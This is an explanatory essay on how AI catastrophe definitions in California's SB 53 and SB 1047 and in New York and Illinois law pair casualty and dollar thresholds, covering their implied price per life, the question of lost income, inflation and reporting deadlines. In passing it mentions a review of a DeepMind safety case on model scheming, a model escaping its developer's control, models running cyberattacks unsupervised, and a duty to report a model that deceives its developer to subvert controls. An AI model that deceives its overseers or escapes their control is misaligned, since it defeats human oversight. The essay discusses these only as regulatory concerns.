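# Deaths and dollars on one scale: how AI catastrophe thresholds combine casualties with economic damage

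## What it means to define catastrophe by deaths or dollars

Several laws and company policies on artificial intelligence (AI) define a catastrophe as an event that either harms at least a certain number of people or causes at least a certain amount of financial loss. Such a definition is a paired threshold. For example, California's SB 53, enacted in September 2025, sets the threshold at more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in property damage or loss.

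Suppose an AI model gives a group the expert help it needs to make a nerve agent, and the group's attack kills 60 people but damages almost no property. Suppose another model, running without human supervision, breaks into several companies' computers and destroys $1.2 billion of their property without killing or injuring anyone. California's paired threshold puts both events in the same legal category, because enough deaths or enough property damage can meet it alone. Investigators would normally report the first as a death toll and the second as a repair bill.

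### Why laws and companies need a severity line

These laws apply to frontier models. The phrase usually means the largest and most capable general-purpose AI systems of the day, which can write software, answer questions about chemistry and draft contracts. California's law defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model that a developer trained with more than 10^26 computing operations (a 1 followed by 26 zeros), including any later fine-tuning. In Wharton's *SB 53*, Jon Iwry gives OpenAI, Anthropic and Google as examples of companies the law covers.

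Such a model can cause harm in many ways, most of them small, such as giving someone bad tax advice or insulting a customer. No developer could publish a safety plan for every one of these, and no state office could read all the plans. A severity threshold limits the list to the risks a company has to assess, report or guard against.

The definition of catastrophe in California's SB 53 matters largely because it determines what developers must disclose. Under the act, as reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a frontier developer with annual revenue above $500 million must publish a document explaining how it tests whether its models could pose a catastrophic risk, meaning a foreseeable and material risk of harm above the paired threshold, and how it reduces that risk. It must also publish a summary of its findings with each new frontier model. If the harm happens,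 the developer has 15 days to tell the state's Office of Emergency Services. The state can seek up to $1 million for a violation. The act sets no standard for the safety measures themselves. As the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025) explained to legislators before the vote, developers need only disclose whether and how they assess and manage catastrophic risks.

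Companies also need to define severe harm in their own safety documents. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) recounts an outside review of a Google DeepMind safety case, a structured argument that one of the company's models lacked the ability to scheme against its developers and so could not cause severe harm that way. Google DeepMind had not defined "severe harm", so the reviewers had to construct a definition before they could continue. They looked at New York's AI law and a British government scale, and settled on more than $1 billion of economic impact, more than 100 deaths, or thousands of casualties.

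A severity threshold does not specify how likely the harm has to be. OpenAI sets its threshold at harm to thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, but gives no numerical probability. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), which grades company policies, criticizes this omission and gives OpenAI no credit for a fully quantified risk tolerance. California's phrase "foreseeable and material risk" does not include a numerical probability either.

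### Trigger, sum and graded scale

California's rule sets separate limits for casualties and economic damage, and an event meets the rule when it exceeds either one. Harm of one kind doesn't count toward the limit for the other.

Under California's rule, an event that kills 45 people and destroys $900 million of property reaches 90 percent of each limit but meets neither. This assumes that at most five other people are seriously injured, since California counts serious injuries together with deaths. An attack that kills 51 people and damages no property does meet the rule, although it causes only six more deaths and $900 million less damage.

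A sum would catch the 45-death event. To build one, an analyst turns the deaths into money, adds the property damage and compares the total with a single limit. That takes a price per person, and the act contains none. It does contain two figures that one can divide. The implied exchange rate of a paired threshold is its dollar figure divided by its number of people, here $1 billion / 50 = $20 million per person. Strictly this is a rate per person killed or seriously injured, because the act treats the two alike. At $20 million each, the 60 deaths in the chemical attack come to $1.2 billion, exactly the damage in the cyberattack. The 45 deaths and $900 million come to $1.8 billion, which makes the one event that the trigger misses the worst of the three. (Government economists use a price with a different origin, the value of a statistical life: what a group of people would together pay for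 small cuts in risk that are expected to prevent one death among them.)

No other price per death would bring the trigger and the sum into agreement. If 51 deaths with no damage are worse than 45 deaths with $900 million of damage, then six deaths outweigh $900 million, and each death counts for more than $150 million. The trigger also includes an event with no deaths and slightly more than $1 billion of damage. If that is worse than the 45-death event too, then 45 deaths count for at most slightly more than $100 million, or about $2.2 million each. No single price can meet both conditions. The $20 million is therefore the rate at which the two limits match, and nobody applying the rule uses it to trade deaths against damage.

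The cruder rule still has advantages. Nobody has to put a dollar value on a life to apply it, and an official who has confirmed 51 deaths doesn't need to count the damage. Much of the work under SB 53 also concerns events that have not happened, and forecasters can't reliably tell 45 future deaths from 51. That difference matters more after a real incident. A developer whose model contributed to 45 deaths might not have to report them to the state, unless they resulted from stolen model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) or a loss of control over the model, which the act makes reportable from the first death or bodily injury.

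A graded scale differs from both because it sorts events into levels, from less to more harmful. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) used one in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, which surveyed 272 experts over three rounds about 24 kinds of AI risk. Their scale runs from 1 (negligible) to 5 (catastrophic), with separate columns for ten kinds of harm, including physical harm, property damage, financial loss and privacy. Between 1 and 99 casualties is level 3, and property damage between $100 million and $10 billion is level 4. If only the dead count as casualties, the cyberattack with no victims therefore ranks a level above the chemical attack with 60 dead, whereas California's rule does not distinguish between them.

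The cause is a much lower exchange rate between people and dollars. Level 4 begins at 100 casualties or $100 million, which is $1 million a person. Level 5 begins at a million deaths or $100 billion, which is $100,000 a person. Saeri and colleagues did not present these as prices, and they concede in a note that the harms described at one level may not be equivalent. For example, level 5 includes both a million deaths and "authoritarian lock-in", which they think might belong closer to 100 million deaths. They also suspect that some experts relied on whichever harm was easiest to quantify, such as financial loss.

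*Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) comes closer to a common unit. It takes a method that engineers use for nuclear plants and spacecraft and adds six levels of harm, defined first in deaths and then in equivalent amounts of other harms. The boundaries in deaths are rounded running products of Fibonacci numbers (the sequence in which each number is the sum of the two before it): 21, then 21 × 34 = 714, then 714 × 55 = 39,270, and so on. Each step up is larger than the last, to reflect how harm can cascade through a society. Level 2 starts at 20 deaths or $200 million and level 3 at 700 deaths or $7 billion, both $10 million per death. Level 4 starts at 40,000 deaths or $40 billion, which is $1 million per death. The $40 billion may be a mistake for $400 billion, since level 5 returns to $10 million per death, though level 6 falls again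 to $800,000.

| Event | California's either/or trigger | Sum at $20 million per person | Level in Saeri and colleagues (people / property) | Level in Wisakanto and colleagues (deaths / money) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 deaths, no damage | Met | $1.2 billion | 3 / 1 | 2 / none |
| No deaths, $1.2 billion | Met | $1.2 billion | 1 / 4 | none / 2 |
| 45 deaths, $900 million | Not met | $1.8 billion | 3 / 4 | 2 / 2 |

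Neither scale has a rule for adding the columns, and inventing one requires care because the levels rank harms without measuring the distances between them. Two harms at level 2 therefore do not make a level 4. *Medical Fine-Tuning Reshapes, Not Reduces, Patient-Facing AI Risk* (2026), a study of medical chatbots, uses the highest level among the harms present because "severity is ordinal, not additive". For example, an answer that tells a patient to stop taking insulin is rated 5, and a harmless tip about a saline rinse in the same answer does not raise it to 6. Applied to the 45-death event on the scale of Saeri and colleagues, this rule gives level 4, the same as $900 million of damage with no deaths, so the 45 deaths do not affect the result. The medical study partly guards against this by also reporting how many kinds of harm are present, which would be two for this event.

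### Three kinds of monetary harm

The dollar side of a paired threshold is ambiguous because "a billion dollars" can refer to quite different losses. In August 2023 Toyota stopped production in Japan because the servers that handled its parts orders ran out of disk space during maintenance. Toyota later explained that the backup ran on the same system and also failed. TRT World's *Production in all 14 Toyota factories in Japan shut over computer 'glitch'* reported 28 idle assembly lines, and the company did not suspect a cyberattack. The harm was that Toyota could not build cars for a time, and neither Toyota's explanation nor the article mentions damage to the plants.

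A hypothetical example shows how property damage, business interruption and economic loss differ. A software fault halts a small factory for five days. Resin hardens inside one machine, which costs $400,000 to replace. That is the property damage. The factory also loses $5 million of income, at $1 million a day, because it cannot operate. That is the business interruption. It pays technicians $600,000 to restore the system, and customers who run out of parts lose $4 million. The economic loss is the total, $10 million. If those proportions held for a larger outage, it would have to cost the economy $25 billion before the property damage reached $1 billion.

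Disaster agencies and insurers already separate physical damage from lost income. UNDRR's *Economic loss* (2017), a glossary entry from the United Nations Office for Disaster Risk Reduction, defines direct loss as the value of destroyed physical assets, which assessors can often establish soon after the event. Indirect loss includes revenue that businesses lose while closed. It may appear late and far from the disaster, and it is harder to measure. NAIC's *Business Interruption and Business Owner Policy*, a guide from the association of US state insurance regulators, describes separate cover for each, but cover for lost income normally pays only if there was physical damage first. The halted factory might get nothing for most of its $5 million. These terms mattered in the pandemic, when many businesses had to close with their premises intact and many policies also excluded viruses. By the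 time of an October 2020 report, insurers had received 201,285 business interruption claims and paid 3,001 of them.

Writers on AI risk switch between property damage and economic impact with little comment. California's $1 billion threshold counts damage to property, including intangible property, but excludes any fall in the value of a company's shares. The reviewers of the Google DeepMind safety case started from a New York figure for property damage and a British one for economic impact, and settled on $1 billion of "economic impact", which a long outage could reach without damaging any property. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) borrowed a 2011 US government threshold that put a national-level event at $1.4 billion of economic consequences. A software failure could meet that threshold far more easily than California's, despite the higher figure, because economic consequences are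 not limited to property damage.

The laws, policies and past events that follow bear on three questions. The first is what a paired threshold implies about the worth of a life. The rates implied by the examples above run from $100,000 a person (level 5 of the scale that the 272 experts used) to roughly $100 million (OpenAI's hundreds of billions of dollars divided by its thousands of people). The second is whether investigators can measure casualties and economic damage equally well, since a death toll and an estimate of lost income rest on such different evidence. The third is whether a single scale can rank a chemical attack against a cyberattack at all, or whether the order depends on where the scale's designers happened to put the boundaries.

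## California: from separate measures to one rule for weapons and cyberattacks

California developed its definition over two bills, both by state senator Scott Wiener. The Legislature passed the first, SB 1047, in August 2024, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. The second, SB 53, became law on September 29, 2025. The earliest draft of SB 1047 measured weapons attacks in casualties and cyberattacks in dollars. SB 53 applies the same casualty and dollar thresholds to both, although a cyberattack must also meet a further condition.

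### How casualties entered the cyber clause

SB 1047 attached heavier consequences to its definition than SB 53 does. Its final version barred developers from releasing a covered model (typically one that cost more than $100 million to train) if there was an unreasonable risk that it would cause or materially enable a "critical harm". The list of harms that counted as critical changed during the year.

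The Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1047* (2024), an analysis for an April 2 hearing, describes the spring version of the bill. That version covered chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapons that resulted in mass casualties and cyberattacks on critical infrastructure that did at least $500 million of damage. It also covered models that autonomously did at least that much damage through conduct that would be a crime for a human, and "other comparably severe threats to public safety and security".

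Each hazard was therefore measured in the unit investigators usually use to report it, but a clause could miss an event that did its harm in the other unit. The cyber clause would not have covered an attack that cut the power to several hospitals and killed 200 patients but caused only $20 million in damage. The weapons clause would not have covered a radiological device that ruined $2 billion of buildings and equipment at a port without hurting anyone. A lawyer would have had to argue that each event was "comparably severe", and the bill contained no method for making the comparison.

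In June 2024, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection added casualties as a second measure alongside dollar damage. It inserted the words "mass casualties or" before the $500 million in the cyber clause, and again in the clause on autonomous crime, but didn't change the weapons clause. The committee's *SB 1047* (2024), an analysis for a hearing on June 18, reproduces the amended text.

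Until the June amendment, the clause on autonomous crime applied to conduct that caused bodily harm or that stole or harmed property, but in either case only if the damage reached $500 million. The clause would not have covered a model that killed 300 people with nobody supervising it unless the model also did that much damage.

The committee explained many of its other amendments at length, but not this one, unless a general remark about updating language "to clarify the bill's scope and requirements" covers it. Another amendment narrowed an exemption for harms that people could cause just as easily without the model. The committee worried that the exemption's old wording might excuse an autonomous robot that went on a stabbing spree. The dollars-only clause would have left that robot outside the definition anyway, so the committee may have changed the clause for the same reason. This is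 a guess, because the committee did not make the connection itself.

People explaining the bill could miss the change. The unsigned *SB 1047 Section-By-Section Summary*, from August 2024, still described cyber and autonomous harm in dollars alone, though it included other late changes, such as a $10 million cost threshold for developers who fine-tune someone else's model.

The version of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) that went to the governor kept casualties as the only measure for weapons, and either casualties or economic damage for cyberattacks and autonomous crime. It also kept the last entry, now for "other grave harms" of comparable severity. That entry had been in the bill since the spring, so the only new element was the casualty measure for cyberattacks and autonomous crime.

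SB 1047 does not define "mass casualties", so it implies no exchange rate between casualties and dollars. If the phrase meant 50 people, the bill's $500 million damage limit would imply $10 million a person, but if it meant 500, the rate would be $1 million. A developer assessing a model before release would have had to choose a number.

In the passages of his veto message that the Assembly committee later quoted, Newsom did not object to any of this. He objected that covering only the largest and most expensive models "could give the public a false sense of security". He also faulted the bill for ignoring whether a system was used in a high-risk setting and for lacking an "empirical trajectory analysis" of what AI systems can do.

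### From 100 people to 50

After the veto, Newsom convened a working group of academics and policy experts, which published its final report in June 2025. Wiener's new bill adopted some of the report's recommendations and, unlike SB 1047, relied mainly on disclosure.

The July 8, 2025 version of SB 53 replaced "mass casualties" with death or serious injury to more than 100 people. The economic limit was more than $1 billion "in damage to rights in money or property". Both limits applied to all four kinds of conduct on the bill's list: expert-level help with a CBRN weapon, conducting or assisting a cyberattack, serious crime with limited human intervention, and escape from the control of the developer or user. The ruined port would now count on its dollar figure alone. But SB 53 had no entry for other harms of comparable severity, so a harm outside the four kinds of conduct could not qualify.

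In its analysis for a July 16 hearing, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection called this a "high threshold" that would capture "only the most dire situations". With Wiener's agreement, the committee lowered the casualty threshold from 100 people to 50 but left the damage threshold at $1 billion, which doubled the implied exchange rate from $10 million to $20 million a person. It also replaced damage to "rights in money or property" with "damage to, or loss of, property", and defined property as tangible or intangible. The analysis listed these changes as clarifying amendments, which the committee also called "technical" and "cleanup", even though one of them halved the casualty threshold.

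The committee gave no reason for choosing 50 deaths or injuries or $1 billion in damage, either in its discussion of the July amendments or in its September analysis of the nearly final text. The act's 16 opening findings, on AI and the need for transparency, contain no explanation either. The committee did account for the bill's other numbers. It compared the computing threshold of 10^26 operations with the European Union's lower one and with SB 1047's. It traced a proposed revenue limit of $100 million to a transparency plan by Anthropic, and said the limit would spare small startups. The rate of $20 million per death or injury can't be read as a considered judgment about what a life or an injury is worth, because it resulted from an unexplained change to only one of the two harm figures.

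The committee's summaries were also less precise than the bill's text. Its July synopsis described the risks as "more than 100 deaths" or $1 billion in damage, and its September synopsis gave "more than 50 deaths". Both leave out the seriously injured. The body of the September analysis still described the financial harm as damage to "rights in money or property", two months after the committee had replaced those words.

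Before September 5, Wiener made further changes, which the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection attributed to concerns among the bill's opponents. One major change concerned cyberattacks. In July it was enough for a model to "conduct or assist in" an attack, but under the act the model must conduct the attack itself, "with no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision". For weapons, expert-level assistance to a human is still enough.

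| Version | Limit for CBRN weapons | Limit for cyberattacks | Which cyberattacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047, March 2024 | Mass casualties | At least $500 million of damage | Attacks on critical infrastructure |
| SB 1047, August 2024 | Mass casualties | Mass casualties, or at least $500 million of damage | Attacks on critical infrastructure that a model conducts or gives precise instructions for |
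| SB 53, July 8, 2025 | More than 100 people or $1 billion | The same | Any attack that a model conducts or assists |
| SB 53, as signed | More than 50 people or $1 billion | The same | Any attack that a model conducts without meaningful human oversight |

If a criminal gang directs a model step by step through a cyberattack, approving each move, and destroys $3 billion of companies' data, the attack on its face falls outside the definition, however large the loss. If the same gang gets expert help from the model with a nerve agent and seriously injures 51 people, the definition applies. SB 1047 would have been stricter on the cyberattack, since the model only had to provide precise instructions, but only if the gang attacked critical infrastructure. The act therefore uses the same casualty and dollar thresholds for both hazards but covers a much narrower set of cyberattacks than of weapons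 attacks.

### Serious injuries, single incidents and property

The casualty limit counts serious injuries together with deaths, so an attack that seriously injures 51 people and kills none meets it. An attack that seriously injures nine people for each one it kills would meet it with about five deaths, which makes the $1 billion damage limit equivalent to about $200 million per death. Government economists would not count injuries and deaths equally, because they value most injuries well below a death.

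The act does not define "serious injury". In AGORA's copy of the text, nearby provisions use "bodily injury" for certain smaller incidents and "serious physical injury" for emergencies that a developer must disclose within 24 hours. This contrast could support a broad reading in which a serious injury need not be physical, so severe psychiatric harm would count. The act also directs courts to construe it liberally to carry out its purposes. However, the listed conduct consists mostly of weapons, attacks and violent or acquisitive crimes, which suggests that the drafters had bodily harm in mind. The narrower reading seems more likely, but even then the text does not make clear whether a broken wrist or a week in hospital is serious enough.

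The act requires all the harm to arise "from a single incident". The July draft had a longer phrase, "a single incident, scheme, or course of conduct", and SB 1047 had counted damage from a series of cyberattacks. Suppose an unsupervised model steals $5 million from each of 300 companies over six months. Under the July wording, the $1.5 billion total would have counted as harm from a scheme or course of conduct. Under the act, the state would have to persuade a court that the 300 thefts are one incident. It could argue that they had one cause, a single model pursuing a single task. The developer could reply that the drafters removed the words that covered such a case, and this is the stronger argument. A self-spreading program that is released once and damages 300 companies on the same day is easier to treat as a single incident.

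The phrase restricts weapons cases less, because a chemical attack usually happens in one place at one time. The phrase could still matter if someone released an agent in three cities over a month and injured 20 people in each.

The developer's activity must also "materially contribute" to the harm. Harm from information that a model provides does not count if the same information is publicly accessible in a substantially similar form from a source other than a foundation model (a large general-purpose AI model). For example, harm from a nerve agent recipe would not count if the recipe were also in an ordinary library book. But under SB 53, a developer can't excuse its model because a competitor's chatbot gives the same answer. This addresses a problem that the Assembly committee noticed in SB 1047 in 2024, that information on the internet might itself have come from another advanced AI.

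On the financial side, wrecked servers count as damaged property, and since intangible property is included, deleted customer records or software very probably count too. Stolen money should also count, since theft is on the list of conduct. If a model copies and publishes a trade secret, the owner still has the file but the secret loses most of its value, and it is debatable whether that is "damage to" intangible property.

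The act does not count falls in share value toward the limit. If a cyberattack destroys $300 million of a company's data and the company's shares lose $5 billion in value, only the $300 million counts.

### Whether lost income counts

A large cyberattack often does most of its harm by stopping work. Suppose an unsupervised model attacks a group of shipping companies, which spend $300 million replacing damaged systems and records and lose $4 billion of income while their ships wait. The total is $4.3 billion if business interruption counts as loss of property, which is well over the $1 billion limit, but only $300 million if it doesn't.

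Several arguments favor counting it. Intangible property is a broad category that arguably includes a company's contracts with its customers. The committee called its removal of "rights in money" clarifying, which suggests that it did not mean to exclude any class of loss, and it was still using the old words in September. The Legislature excluded one purely financial loss, the fall in share prices, and a lawyer could infer that other financial losses still count. Anthropic described the harm in its letter supporting the bill as "a mass casualty incident or substantial monetary damages". The instruction to construe the act liberally also supports counting it, since the act's findings name AI-enabled hacking among the dangers.

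The opposing argument starts from the definition's wording, which refers to damage to property or loss of property. Income that a company never earned is not something it owned and then lost, and the shipping companies still have their ships. Insurers make the same distinction when they cover damaged premises and lost income separately. The drafters could also have followed the broader wording in SB 1047, whose cyber clause referred to $500 million "of damage" without tying the damage to property, while its clause on autonomous crime did mention property damage and property loss. The equity exclusion can support either side. On this reading, it may show that the Legislature wanted to exclude losses that follow from damage but are not themselves damage.

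The text better supports the second view. Anthropic's letter was a supporter's paraphrase, and a committee that repeats old wording can't restore words the Legislature removed. Under that view, the $300 million for damaged systems and records would count, but the $4 billion would not. A cautious developer might still include lost income when assessing its models, since nothing in the act forbids considering a wider set of harms. The answer would also affect other states, because New York and Illinois later adopted the same figures.

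On this reading, SB 53 raised the financial threshold by much more than the nominal increase from $500 million to $1 billion. An outage with the same proportions as the halted factory described earlier would have to cost the economy $25 billion to reach SB 53's threshold. It would have reached SB 1047's at $500 million, if "damage" in that bill covered every kind of loss. SB 53 did not narrow the casualty threshold to a comparable degree.

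### A dollar figure that inflation erodes

SB 1047 would have adjusted its dollar amounts, including the $500 million threshold, every year from January 2026 to match changes in California's consumer price index, rounded to the nearest $100. SB 53 has no such provision, so its $1 billion threshold stays the same unless the Legislature amends it.

Inflation gradually changes how the two limits compare. If prices rise by 3 percent a year, $1 billion in ten years will buy what about $744 million buys now, and the implied exchange rate will have fallen, in today's money, from $20 million a person to about $14.9 million. Under SB 1047's method, the $500 million would have grown to about $672 million over the same period and kept its real value. Inflation makes the property limit easier to reach but leaves the casualty limit at 50 people, so more cyberattacks will qualify over time without anyone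 deciding that they should.

A regular review could correct this, but the one in the act doesn't cover the definition of "catastrophic risk". By January 1, 2027, and every year after that, California's Department of Technology must recommend to the Legislature whether to update three other definitions: "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer". The department must consider similar thresholds that federal law or international standards use for managing catastrophic risk, but only to decide which models and companies the act should cover. The working group had urged policymakers to provide ways "to update specific quantitative values" and to replace the measures altogether if necessary. It was writing about how to choose the models and developers that a law covers, and the Legislature followed its advice for that purpose only. Legislators can still change the harm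 figures at any time with a new bill.

### Incidents below the threshold

The rules for reporting smaller incidents to the state treat bodily harm and property damage very differently.

SB 1047 required a report within 72 hours of any incident that demonstrably increased the risk of a critical harm, so the theft of model weights could qualify before it harmed anyone. The July draft of SB 53 made any unauthorized access to a model's weights reportable, even if it caused no harm. It also made a loss of control reportable if it damaged property. The final act limited both provisions to cases that result in death or bodily injury.

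Suppose thieves copy a model's weights and the model then destroys $900 million worth of other companies' data. If nobody is hurt, neither provision applies, and the damage is too small to count as a catastrophe. But if the thieves' use of the model causes one minor injury, the developer has to report the theft. Below the main threshold, no amount of property damage is enough to trigger either provision, even though the main definition treats property damage as a full alternative to casualties.

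The whistleblower chapter of the same act uses another definition. It counts a theft of weights that results in death, bodily injury, "or damage to, or loss of, property", with no minimum amount. The chapter uses this definition to identify the employees it protects, those whose work includes assessing or managing the risk of such incidents. It does not add to the incidents that the company must report to the state. An engineer who guards against thefts that might cost customers money could therefore be protected as a whistleblower, although the company would have no duty to report such a theft. The chapter also applies the catastrophic risk definition to foundation models in general, not only to those above the computing threshold. Nobody gave a reason for the mismatch over property, which may be left over from an earlier draft.

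The narrowing works against one of the working group's aims. The group had recommended incident reporting partly because other industries learn from "near misses, and other unforeseen hazards" before they become disasters. A stolen model that has not yet hurt anyone is a near miss. The act still requires developers to report one kind of incident even if no one has been harmed. A developer must report a model that deceives it to subvert the developer's controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, if the episode demonstrates a materially increased catastrophic risk.

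### Objections to the scope

In letters the committee printed in September 2025, opponents' main complaint about the act's scope was which companies it covered. They did not argue that the threshold of 50 people or $1 billion was too high or too low. The California Chamber of Commerce and two technology trade groups wrote that the act's heavier duties would miss small developers with dangerous models, and gave the Chinese company DeepSeek as an example. Newsom had made a similar point about small models when he vetoed SB 1047. Supporters of the act replied that small firms should not carry the same burden, and Anthropic thought such firms were less likely to build powerful models. The act's findings acknowledge that smaller companies may pose significant catastrophic risk in the future and that further legislation may then be necessary.

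The list of conduct also leaves out a danger that the committee's own analysis described. If hospitals and banks all depend on a few frontier models, a flaw in one of them could disrupt whole sectors. But the definition covers only weapons, cyberattacks, four listed crimes and escapes from control, so an ordinary flaw falls outside it. If a faulty model gave dozens of hospitals the wrong drug doses and 80 patients died, the deaths would meet the casualty limit, but the definition would still not apply. SB 1047 might have covered the case, because it included crimes of recklessness and gross negligence as well as intentional ones. The committee justified the shorter list by saying that each item on it used to require expert knowledge, so frontier models add something new to the danger. That is a fair reason for including weapons and hacking, but it doesn't explain why deaths from a model's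 errors should matter less.

The committee had defended the high threshold as deliberate. In 2024 it told critics who considered SB 1047 onerous that the bill prohibited the use of models "only in extreme cases". That defense made sense for a bill that could keep a product off the market, but it is weaker for SB 53, where crossing the threshold usually means that a company has to submit a written document to the state.

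The trade groups also objected to the reporting deadline, arguing that a developer may not know all the facts within 15 days of discovering an incident. The deadline is harder to apply to property damage than to casualties. After a chemical attack, hospitals and coroners can usually establish within days whether more than 50 people are dead or seriously injured. After a cyberattack, companies may need months to add up the damage to their property, and a developer could maintain that it had not discovered a $1 billion incident until the total passed $1 billion. The act allows a developer to amend its first report as it learns more, but it does not specify how much of the damage someone must have counted before the 15 days begin.

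## New York and Illinois: the same numbers, and who would measure the damage

New York first set its own threshold and then replaced it with California's. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the state's RAISE Act on December 19, 2025. The text she signed, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), defined "critical harm" as the death or serious injury of 100 or more people or at least $1 billion of damages "to rights in money or property". She signed an overhauled version on March 27, 2026, according to the law firm Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). That version, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, adopts California's term "catastrophic risk" and the state's two limits: more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or over $1 billion of property damaged or lost. Illinois adopted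 the same definition in July 2026.

### How 100 people became 50

The change doubled New York's implied exchange rate from $10 million to $20 million a person, as the committee amendment in California had done the previous July. New York also dropped the words "rights in money" along with the number 100, which made the financial threshold harder to meet. The new definition therefore covers more events that hurt people and probably fewer that only cost money.

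Accounts of the negotiations do not mention anyone arguing for this. City & State New York's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs, but lawmakers still got some wins* (2025) reports that Hochul opened with a proposal nearly identical to California's SB 53. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026) says she reportedly threatened to veto the bill if she couldn't replace its whole text with California's. Legislators fought for a shorter reporting deadline, a new state office and more detailed safety plans, but City & State does not describe any dispute over the casualty number.

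Hochul gave only a general explanation. *Governor Hochul Signs Cutting-Edge AI Legislation* (Berman and Oberfield, 2025) quotes her approval message, in which she objected that the bill imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity" and promised "standardized criteria" for what companies publish. Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul signs sweeping AI safety bill* (2025) reported that industry lobbyists had argued for uniform state laws. The trade group Tech:NYC, in its *Statement Following the Signing of the RAISE Act* (2025), welcomed the deal as a step toward "reducing patchwork policy". New York most likely got the number 50 because it came with the rest of California's text.

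The amended act dropped the December text's ban on large developers deploying a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. As with SB 53, a high threshold is harder to justify in a law about disclosure. That could be a better reason for lowering the casualty threshold, but it would also apply to the dollar threshold, which stayed at $1 billion.

### Illinois and the federal bills

Governor JB Pritzker signed Illinois SB 315 on July 6, 2026. He presented it as something Congress should have done, according to WTTW News' *Pritzker Signs Landmark AI Regulation Bill That Aims to Mitigate Risks* (2026). Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) counts it as the third state law built on the same template. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* defines catastrophic risk in almost the same words as New York's law,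 so the open questions about California's wording, such as whether lost income counts, now apply to all three states.

What Illinois adds is an outside audit. From January 1, 2028, a large frontier developer must hire an independent auditor every year. Neither party may have a financial interest in the other, and the developer can't make the fee depend on the result. The auditor reports whether the company has substantially complied with the rules on safety frameworks and published reports, and assesses its internal controls. The company must then publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report. (Cooley describes New York's original act as requiring audits too, but the December text only tells developers to review their own protocols once a year.)

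The auditor would not estimate the damage from a cyberattack, because the audit covers the section of the act on frameworks and the duty to report incidents is in another section. But a framework has to describe how the company identifies critical safety incidents, and the company has to follow its framework. So if a company's framework included a method for estimating losses, an auditor could check whether the company had used it. The act does not require a company to have such a method.

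Two proposals in Congress use the same pair of figures. One is a discussion draft that Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released on June 4, 2026, described in DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026). Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026) gives its threshold as more than 50 people or more than $1 billion, and notes that the draft would stop states from legislating on how companies build AI systems. The other is a bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *The FRONTIER Act* (2026), which would use licensed outside assessors to review the largest developers. It went to two House committees on July 23, according to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026). A number that a California committee chose without giving a reason is now in three state laws and these two federal proposals.

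### What the threshold triggers

New York and Illinois copy California's rules on published frameworks and on risk summaries for new models. In all three states, a large developer must also send the state a summary of the risks from its internal use of its models, normally every three months. The states differ more in what happens after an incident.

| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
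| Framework required from | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2028 |
| Deadline for an incident report | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| What starts the clock | Discovery of the incident | A determination, or facts that support a reasonable belief | Facts that support a reasonable belief |
| Who receives the report | Office of Emergency Services | New office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency management agency and Attorney General |
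| Maximum civil penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| Yearly outside audit | No | No | Yes, from 2028 |

These penalties are for failing to publish, to report truthfully or to follow the company's own framework, not for the harm itself. A developer that followed its framework and reported a $5 billion cyberattack on time would owe nothing under any of the three acts, although victims could still sue it under other laws. In New York and Illinois, every frontier developer must report, but only large ones can be penalized for not reporting. The discussion draft in Congress has much larger penalties, of up to $1 million a day, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*.

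New York and Illinois also provided a way to revisit the harm figures, which California's yearly review does not cover. New York's new office must report every year from 2028, and the Illinois agency every year from 2029. Their reports must include any updates they recommend to their acts as a whole, so they can address the harm figures.

### A cyberattack whose estimated cost triples

In a hypothetical case, an unsupervised frontier model breaks into 300 companies in one night and destroys data and equipment. The known damage is $400 million after a week and $1.3 billion six months later. No one is hurt, and all the loss is property damage, so the dispute over lost income does not arise.

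If the total passes $1 billion on day 182 and a California developer treats that as the day of discovery, its report is due on day 197.

New York and Illinois require a report once the developer knows enough to support a reasonable belief that a critical safety incident "has occurred". In this example, the model did most of the damage on the first night, but the companies have been slow to count it. Suppose the $400 million comes from the first 100 companies to finish counting, and the developer knows that 200 others were hit. At the same average of $4 million each, the total would be $1.2 billion. The reporting period would then arguably start on day 7, making the report due on day 10. The three states' deadlines as written differ by only 12 days, but here the reports could arrive 187 days apart.

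The developer could reasonably reply that the first companies to report may be the worst hit, in which case multiplying their average by 300 overstates the total, and that it may not know how many companies the model attacked. New York's act also lets the 72 hours run from "a determination" that an incident has occurred, so a developer could claim that it had not yet made one. The better reading is that the 72 hours start at the determination or the reasonable belief, whichever comes first, since otherwise the words about reasonable belief would add very little. Illinois avoided this problem by leaving out the determination.

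The developer first decides whether the damage meets the threshold, based on what it knows about other companies' losses. The state agency can review a report once it receives one, and New York and Illinois also accept reports from the public, including a victim or its insurer. If the Attorney General thinks the developer waited too long, a court decides whether the facts on day 7 were enough to require a report. None of the three acts specifies who should estimate the damage, how to do it, or when the count must end. New York's office can make rules, and could settle some of these questions before the act takes effect in January.

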